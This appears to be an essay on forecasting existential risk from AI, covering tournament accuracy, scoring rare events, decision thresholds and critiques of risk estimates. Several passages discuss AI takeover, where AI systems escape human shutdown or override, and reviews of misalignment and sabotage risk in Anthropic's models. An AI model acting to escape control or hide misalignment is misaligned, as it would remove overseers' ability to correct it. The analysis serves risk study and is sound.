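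Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent, according to Longterm Wiki. The organisers rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Even so, neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

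In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The participants then looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most. This is more promising than another debate because it makes both sides say what they would count as evidence.

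#### Who was right about the first few years

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and FRI scored the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
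| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. But they are closely linked, because they all resulted from the same improvements in language models. If their correlation is 0.7, they count as 1.3 independent cases, and the ratio falls to about 4. That ratio supports only the experts' view of how fast AI would improve, and is very little evidence about whether AI will kill everyone.

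The experts' optimism about technology did not help them elsewhere. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

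Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but the typical participant beat neither a rule that predicts no change nor one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts helped a lot. The medians did slightly better than predicting no change, but there was no sign that they beat extending the trend.

### Mathematics and the newer panels

People kept underestimating AI in mathematics. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Each of these seven famous problems carries a million-dollar prize. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician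 just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was in a form that a computer can check line by line, and it passed the check.

Some forecasters who doubted this would happen so soon will still get good scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025 and has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, had asked about the same prize problems. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave only a 2 percent chance for 2027. The question requires recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication, so a proof from November 2026 can't count before late 2028. The Clay Institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution Mayland mentions, and a similar delay would make even the 2030 question resolve as "no".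 He read the rules well, but his score will be a misleading measure of how well he foresaw progress in mathematics.

Unclear wording is a problem for the panel's own reports too. *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* objects that FRI presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress, when the question asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, describe progress as rapid.

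The panel's forecasts for AI agents also look too cautious. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026 that asked about METR's time horizons at a success rate of 80 percent instead of 50. The best result when the survey began was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

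Forecasts about AI have erred in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its 2025 survey was about right on AI test scores, too low on companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

Astral Codex Ten gives two explanations for the repeated misses, and both could be true. The misses might all come from one mistake, because AI abilities are linked, so someone who underestimated progress from 2022 to 2026 would have got dozens of questions wrong. Or the usual method of starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly might work badly for AI. The first explanation is a good reason not to count every miss as separate evidence, but it gives forecasters no reason to expect progress to slow to match their old predictions.

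The newest estimates of catastrophic risk come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. The forecast for 2100 therefore depends heavily on the pace of progress up to 2030, which people will be able to observe within four years.

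### Does short-range accuracy support long-range claims?

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on the first 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. We therefore can't settle what to believe about 2100 by trusting the people who are best at forecasting next year.

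Short-range forecasting skill could not settle this particular dispute because people on both sides had about the same amount of it, but it may still be useful over long periods. The first 38 questions were also mostly about things like energy costs and test scores, on which people could easily agree even if they disagreed about whether to expect a disaster in 2080.

There is some evidence that forecasting skill lasts. In the 25-year study, the nuclear specialists were ahead after five years and still ahead after 25. But the forecasts were cumulative, so anyone who correctly forecast a Pakistani nuclear test within five years also got credit for it at ten and 25 years. A fairer comparison would score only the events of the later years.

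Superforecasters earned their title over much shorter periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a study in which they predicted events 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but 2075 is nearly 18,000 days away. The same article reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a prominent forecasting competition, in September 2026. The competition's questions were due within months, so the win is hardly any evidence of how well AI systems forecast over decades.

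The method used to reach a forecast can also matter as much as the forecaster's skill. In *How Not To Predict The Future*, Molly Hickman, a member of the respected forecasting group Samotsvety, describes estimating the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in two ways. She got 16.1 percent by multiplying the chances of six steps, from whether powerful AI is feasible to whether a loss of control would be catastrophic. She got 1.7 percent by multiplying the chances that AI would have the motive, the means and the opportunity at the same time. Both methods looked reasonable to her, yet the gap between her two answers is slightly bigger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters in the tournament. Forecasters could soon see which method worked better on a question about next month, but not on one about 2100.

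### Telling 1 percent from 0.1 percent

Even if forecasters kept perfect records and we waited long enough, we would struggle to score forecasts of rare events. The table shows how forecasts of 1 percent and 0.1 percent score. It includes the *logarithmic score*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Lower is better for this score too.

| Forecast | Brier score, no event | Brier score, event | Log score, no event | Log score, event |
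|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |

When nothing happens, the Brier scores are almost the same. Over a hundred such questions, the total difference is about 0.01. Saying 51 percent instead of 50 percent about something that didn't happen would add that much to a forecaster's score on a single question.

The less accurate forecaster can easily get the better score. If each of a hundred independent events has a true probability of 1 percent, there is a 37 percent chance that none occurs, and then a forecaster who said 0.1 percent scores better under both scoring rules than one who said 1 percent. We would need about 3,800 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of showing, at the usual level of significance, that the 1 percent forecaster has the better average Brier score. Comparing likelihoods directly takes fewer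 questions. After about 330 questions without an event, the likelihood ratio reaches 20 in favour of 0.1 percent over 1 percent. But separating 0.1 percent from 0.2 percent this way would take about 3,000 questions, and nobody has even 330 independent chances to observe an AI catastrophe.

Earthquake researchers have the same difficulty with far more data. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) examines forecasts for events with a true probability of 0.1 percent, using between 2,000 and 20,000 cases. It recommends calculating in advance whether the expected amount of data could distinguish the forecasts. Anyone planning a tournament on AI risk should do the same. Forecasters of similar skill are hard to tell apart even on everyday questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasting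 systems over a season, but by so little that luck could easily explain the difference.

The choice of scoring rule matters more for rare events. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a true probability of 10 percent. A forecast of zero gets an average Brier score of 0.1, and a forecast of 25 percent gets 0.1125. Lower is better, so the forecaster who called the event impossible gets the better score. Under the logarithmic rule, that forecaster's score becomes infinitely bad the first time the event happens. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic rule for catastrophes because it penalises overconfidence better. It still can't make up for a lack of events.

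*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging forecasters only after a disaster rewards people who always predict extremes, because nobody looks at their false alarms. If a serious AI accident happens in 2030, journalists will probably look for whoever predicted it, and they should also check what else that person predicted. Similarly, judging forecasters only on quiet years rewards people who always say that nothing will happen.

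### What to score within two years

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found in 2020 that experts considered checking partly unresolved forecasts one of the most important problems in AI forecasting. A forecast for 2075 will stay unresolved for a long time, but its author can test parts of it by the end of 2028.

| Part of the forecast | How to test it within two years | How much success should count |
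|---|---|---|
| Wording | Invent several futures and ask two outsiders which of them would make the forecast true. | Nothing by itself, but if the outsiders disagree, nobody will be able to score the forecast. |
| Arithmetic | Check that the yearly risks add up to the final probability. | Almost nothing, though a failure means that at least one number is wrong. |
| Trend | Predict the next two years' figures and compare the errors with those of a simple extension of the trend. | Some support for the date. Ten hits on linked measures may count as only one or two. |
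| Mechanism | Predict the result of an experiment on current AI systems for which a critic expects a different result. | Usually the most, in proportion to how much less likely the result was on the critic's view. |
| Final outcome | Wait to see whether a catastrophe happens. | Almost nothing if the two years are quiet. |

People often get the arithmetic wrong, so it is worth checking. A risk of 1 percent a year comes to 39 percent over the 49 years to the end of 2075, so someone who puts the risk at 1 percent a year now and 10 percent overall must expect the annual risk to fall steeply. In the 25-year study, most people who thought there was a real risk in the first five years raised their estimates too little for the later periods.

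A test of the mechanism can be much more informative than two quiet years if the forecaster says in advance how the result bears on the long-range claim. For example, a forecaster might give the broad version of the conquest argument a probability of 10 percent and predict that, in an experiment by 2028, at least a fifth of office workers will follow an AI system's advice when it conflicts with their employer's rules. They think this result is 60 percent likely if the broad claim is true and 40 percent likely if it is false. Their probability for the broad claim should then rise to about 14 percent if the prediction comes true and fall to about 7 percent if it fails.

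## Deciding whether the support is enough to act on

Suppose the office experiment raises the forecaster's probability for the broad version of the conquest argument to 14 percent. Whether that is enough to act on depends on the proposed action, because a study, a minor regulation and a ten-year halt to AI development need very different amounts of support.

| Decision | Example | What is enough |
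|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Pay historians to list failed conquests as well as successful ones. | Some possible finding would change a later decision, and the study costs less than the better decision would save. |
| Take a cheap precaution | Require AI companies to report serious incidents. | The risk is probably above a low threshold, and a false alarm would do little harm. |
| Impose a large cost | Stop companies from training more capable systems for ten years. | The risk is above a much higher threshold on most reasonable assumptions, and separate evidence shows that the measure would work. |

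### How the cost of a mistake changes the standard

Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

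Suppose a manufacturer loses three times as much by selling a bad batch of buckles as it gains by selling a sound one. Selling is worthwhile if the batch has more than a 75 percent chance of being sound. If a bad batch of a drug does 9,999 times as much harm as a sound batch does good, that chance has to exceed 99.99 percent.

Some philosophers objected that a scientist should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 80 percent has accepted the hypothesis that 80 percent is the right figure, and accepting it takes another judgment about whether the evidence is good enough.

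Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. In his example, the probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be high enough to inoculate a pet monkey but too low to inoculate a child. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, either the vet or the doctor gets the wrong advice, while giving the probability helps both. The problem is worse for a general law, because people will use it in many decisions where mistakes have different consequences. Jeffrey added that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered Rudner's reply one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

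Forecasters should mostly follow Jeffrey, because a forecast for 2075 will serve decisions that its author cannot foresee. If the author turns 5 percent into "likely" because a takeover would be terrible, a government that then weighs the harm will count it twice. But Rudner is right about the smaller choices that go into the number. Someone who lists conquests has to decide how long to search for failures and how to classify doubtful cases, and it is reasonable to take more care when a mistake would do more harm.

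### Working out the threshold

Suppose a measure costs 1 and would avert a loss of 1,000. If the loss has probability *p* without the measure, the measure saves 1,000*p* on average, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.1 percent. Jeffrey applied the same calculation to Socrates' view that people should look for knowledge even if they might never find it. If knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort, searching is rational even when the chance of success is about one in a thousand.

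Few measures remove a whole risk, and some create risks of their own. For example, a halt in one country might let a less careful developer elsewhere get ahead. If a measure costs *C*, removes a share *e* of the risk and does an average of *h* in harm, it is worthwhile when

*p* > (*C* + *h*)/(1,000*e*)

A 0.5 percent chance of causing the loss of 1,000 adds 5 to the average harm.

| Cost | Share of the risk removed | Chance of causing the loss | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
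|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | None | 0.1% |
| 1 | All | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 1 | A tenth | None | 1% |
| 1 | A tenth | 0.5% | 6% |
| 50 | Half | None | 10% |

The 2022 tournament's median estimates of extinction risk from AI, 3 percent from experts and 0.38 percent from superforecasters, are both above the threshold for the first measure, so a government considering it doesn't need to know which group is right. That matters for the second and third measures, because only the experts' estimate is above their thresholds. Neither estimate is high enough to justify the last two.

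A rough estimate can be enough to act on. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 1 percent. The average is about 0.5 percent, which is five times the first threshold, even though the actual risk may well be far below that threshold. If the decision cannot wait, the average is the figure to use. Nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent estimate, so the forecaster needs to defend that estimate, and the probability assigned to it, most carefully.

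If the decision can wait, roughness is a reason to investigate. Suppose a measure costs 8 and removes the whole risk. On the forecaster's average it would save about 5, so it isn't worthwhile yet. But a study that revealed the true risk would have an even chance of finding that it is 1 percent, in which case the measure would save 10 at a cost of 8. The study is therefore worth up to half of 2, or 1, provided that the disaster does not happen in the meantime. Evidence that is too weak to justify an expensive measure can be strong enough to justify a study. (A real study would reveal less, and so be worth less.)

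### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the estimates

This arithmetic helps only if someone can supply a credible *p*. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can do this for human extinction caused by AI. They don't object to such forecasts as research or as a guide for private decisions. But a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and they think a number without good evidence doesn't provide one. They consider three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic.

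One way to estimate a risk is to use a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers they count as similar. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI based on animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps show whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

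The thousandfold spread in Freitas-Groff's base rates supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint. Estimates this far apart might still be enough to justify a decision that requires little sacrifice. Suppose the right figure is either his 0.005 percent for other extinction threats or his 6.7 percent for a newly arrived species. If the second figure has more than about a 1.4 percent chance of being right, the weighted average is above 0.1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that judging whether the chance is that high would be another guess.

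A forecaster could instead rely on a theory. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how the frequency falls as the size rises. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but this is much shakier than the asteroid calculations and does not address loss of control. A forecaster can use Kokotajlo's mechanism to identify which conditions to check, but it does not supply a probability.

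The remaining support is forecasters' judgment, which varied widely in the 2022 tournament. The middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.25 to 12 percent. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1 percent or more, and another quarter were close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone could offer. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to work on it or take up forecasting. Track records cannot correct this, because scoring rules barely penalise overestimating rare risks. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to expose a forecaster who never goes below 1 percent but is otherwise perfect.

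They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk because, they say, only the high estimates are being used to argue for restrictions. This makes their account of bias one-sided. In the same tournament, both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, which could have made their estimates of the danger too low.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction.

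### The replies

One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, it is hard to see how they can know that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. This objection looks right, because a government that leaves AI unrestricted is acting as if the risk is below some threshold, whether or not it names a figure.

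Another reader pointed out that the estimates usually leave unclear what people will do about the danger. The chance that an asteroid will wipe us out might be near zero because we would deflect it, but that would be a bad reason not to prepare. The reader thought AI has no clear "do nothing" baseline, because companies make their products controllable anyway. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here. A forecaster can avoid most of this problem by estimating the risk if a government does not adopt one particular measure and companies behave as they otherwise would.

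Some of the dispute also comes from using extinction as the outcome. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* shares Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism of extinction forecasts, but points out that a nuclear war AI helped start would be unthinkable even if humanity survived it. Smaller catastrophes enter the calculation with a lower loss, but forecasts of them can draw on more past cases.

#### Price's low bar

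The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather had affected the seals in its booster rockets. The booster supplier's engineers had argued for hours against launching, but NASA officials were scornful and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed later put the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. Price argues that people often have to work with rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

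For AI, he suggests a limit based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. The comparison is loose because the AI equivalent of a flight could be a task, a model or a year. A limit of 1 in 10 million over fifty years would be 500 times as strict as Freitas-Groff's average of 1 in 20,000 for other extinction threats.

Price also answers the objection known as Pascal's mugging, which is that if tiny probabilities count, somebody could justify almost any demand by describing a big enough disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry about treating extinction as an almost infinite loss. Price replies that people's probability estimates for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor distrust those estimates. A better safeguard is to include the harm that a proposed measure might do. At a probability of one in a billion, a forecaster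 usually has no better reason to think that the measure would prevent the disaster than that it would cause one, so the calculation gives no reason to adopt or reject it.

#### Who has to prove what

Price thinks the burden of proof falls more heavily on people who dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring it could do so much harm. Emergency rooms follow similar reasoning when they treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients to avoid missing a real heart attack. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on people who want to restrict AI, much as criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

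The two positions are compatible if the burden of proof depends on the decision. Someone who wants to end all research on AI takeover should have to show that the risk is negligible, while someone who wants a ten-year halt should have to show that the risk is substantial and that a halt would reduce it.

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, considered a different reason to demand strong evidence. The claim that AI will make this the most important century in history sounds so unlikely that it seems to need extraordinary evidence. He replied that this century is already unusual, for example because the economy is growing at a rate it could not sustain for another ten thousand years. This is a good reason to start with a higher prior than for a century picked at random, but it raises the prior for many kinds of dramatic change, of which AI taking control is only one.

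### Asking the same of safety claims

The threshold also applies to a company that wants to skip a precaution. If the precaution costs 1 and would remove the whole risk of losing 1,000, the company should have to show that the risk is below 0.1 percent. If its only evidence is a clean record, it would need about 3,000 independent trials without a disaster.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of 15 July. It rated as low the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's training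 or safeguards. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as fairly lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the report.

A conclusion that rests on models' limited capabilities does not hold for long, because AI companies are working to remove the limits. Suppose a model would have to complete tasks 100 times as long as it can now before it could cause a catastrophe. That would take 6.6 doublings, or 2.4 to 3.6 years at the two METR doubling times used earlier, 131 and 196 days. Even a 10,000-fold margin would last only about five to seven years. A forecast of safety until 2075 therefore needs support that holds as models improve, such as repeated tests in which staff find the faults that colleagues have hidden in increasingly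 capable models.

Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February and raised it to "low" in August, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the separate danger from AI that automates AI research. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

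Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also generalises from a few cases. It argues partly that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. Because one company made all those models, they may count as little more than one independent case. The report acknowledges as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale, and it restricts its conclusion to particular models. Anthropic's 2025 assessment was restricted too. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) noted that it applied to future models only within a stated scope. Anyone who cited these reports as evidence about the 2040s would be going beyond what they claim.

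Breakthrough Journal observes that every prominent incident of AI misbehaviour happened in training or testing, and none in a commercial product with reasonable safeguards. This gives some reassurance about the products on sale in 2026, but not about later ones.

Alarming claims need checking just as much. METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research came from four researchers who spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment, whether its conclusion is worrying or reassuring.

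In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own views. She also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months. If she is right about this, a confident assurance about the next fifty years would need far better evidence than anyone has published.

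### A form for reporting the forecast

A forecaster can put everything a decision-maker needs on one page. The table below does this for the conquest argument, using invented probabilities.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | By the end of 2075, no human institution will be able to shut down or overrule the AI systems that make most large decisions. |
| Breadth | The forecast relies on the general claim that a far more capable newcomer can take control, in any period and whether the newcomer is human or artificial. It does not assume that this usually happens. |
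| Effective number of cases | Three conquests, worth about 1.5 independent cases. Kokotajlo went looking for successes, so they are very weak evidence about frequency. |
| Prior | 5%, from judgment. Reasonable people might choose anything from 1% to 10%. |
| Mechanism | The newcomer wants control, has an advantage that others cannot copy in time, and finds allies before the defenders see the danger. |
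| Tests of transfer | None yet. An experiment by 2028 will test whether office workers follow AI advice against their employer's rules. |
| Range | 1% to 14%, with a central estimate of 6%. |
| Decision served | Whether to adopt a measure that is worthwhile above 1%. The forecast does not support a halt that is worthwhile only above 10%. |
| Early signs that would change it | Up: staff find fewer planted faults as models become more capable. Down: staff keep finding most of them, and office workers refuse the AI's advice. |

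The range comes from varying the prior and the likelihood ratio of the three conquests. The lowest figure combines a prior of 1 percent with a ratio of 1, at which the conquests make no difference. The highest combines a prior of 10 percent with a ratio of 1.5, and the central estimate combines 5 percent with 1.2. If the office experiment has the same likelihoods as before, success would raise the central estimate to about 9 percent and failure would lower it to about 4 percent.

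In the completed form, the conquests move the central estimate only from 5 to 6 percent, so a critic should spend most of the time on the prior. Someone who forecasts that people will still be in control in 2075 should fill in the same form. They will have the most trouble with the mechanism line, because "The models are not capable enough" was a reasonable entry for July 2026, but a forecast for 2075 needs a different one.
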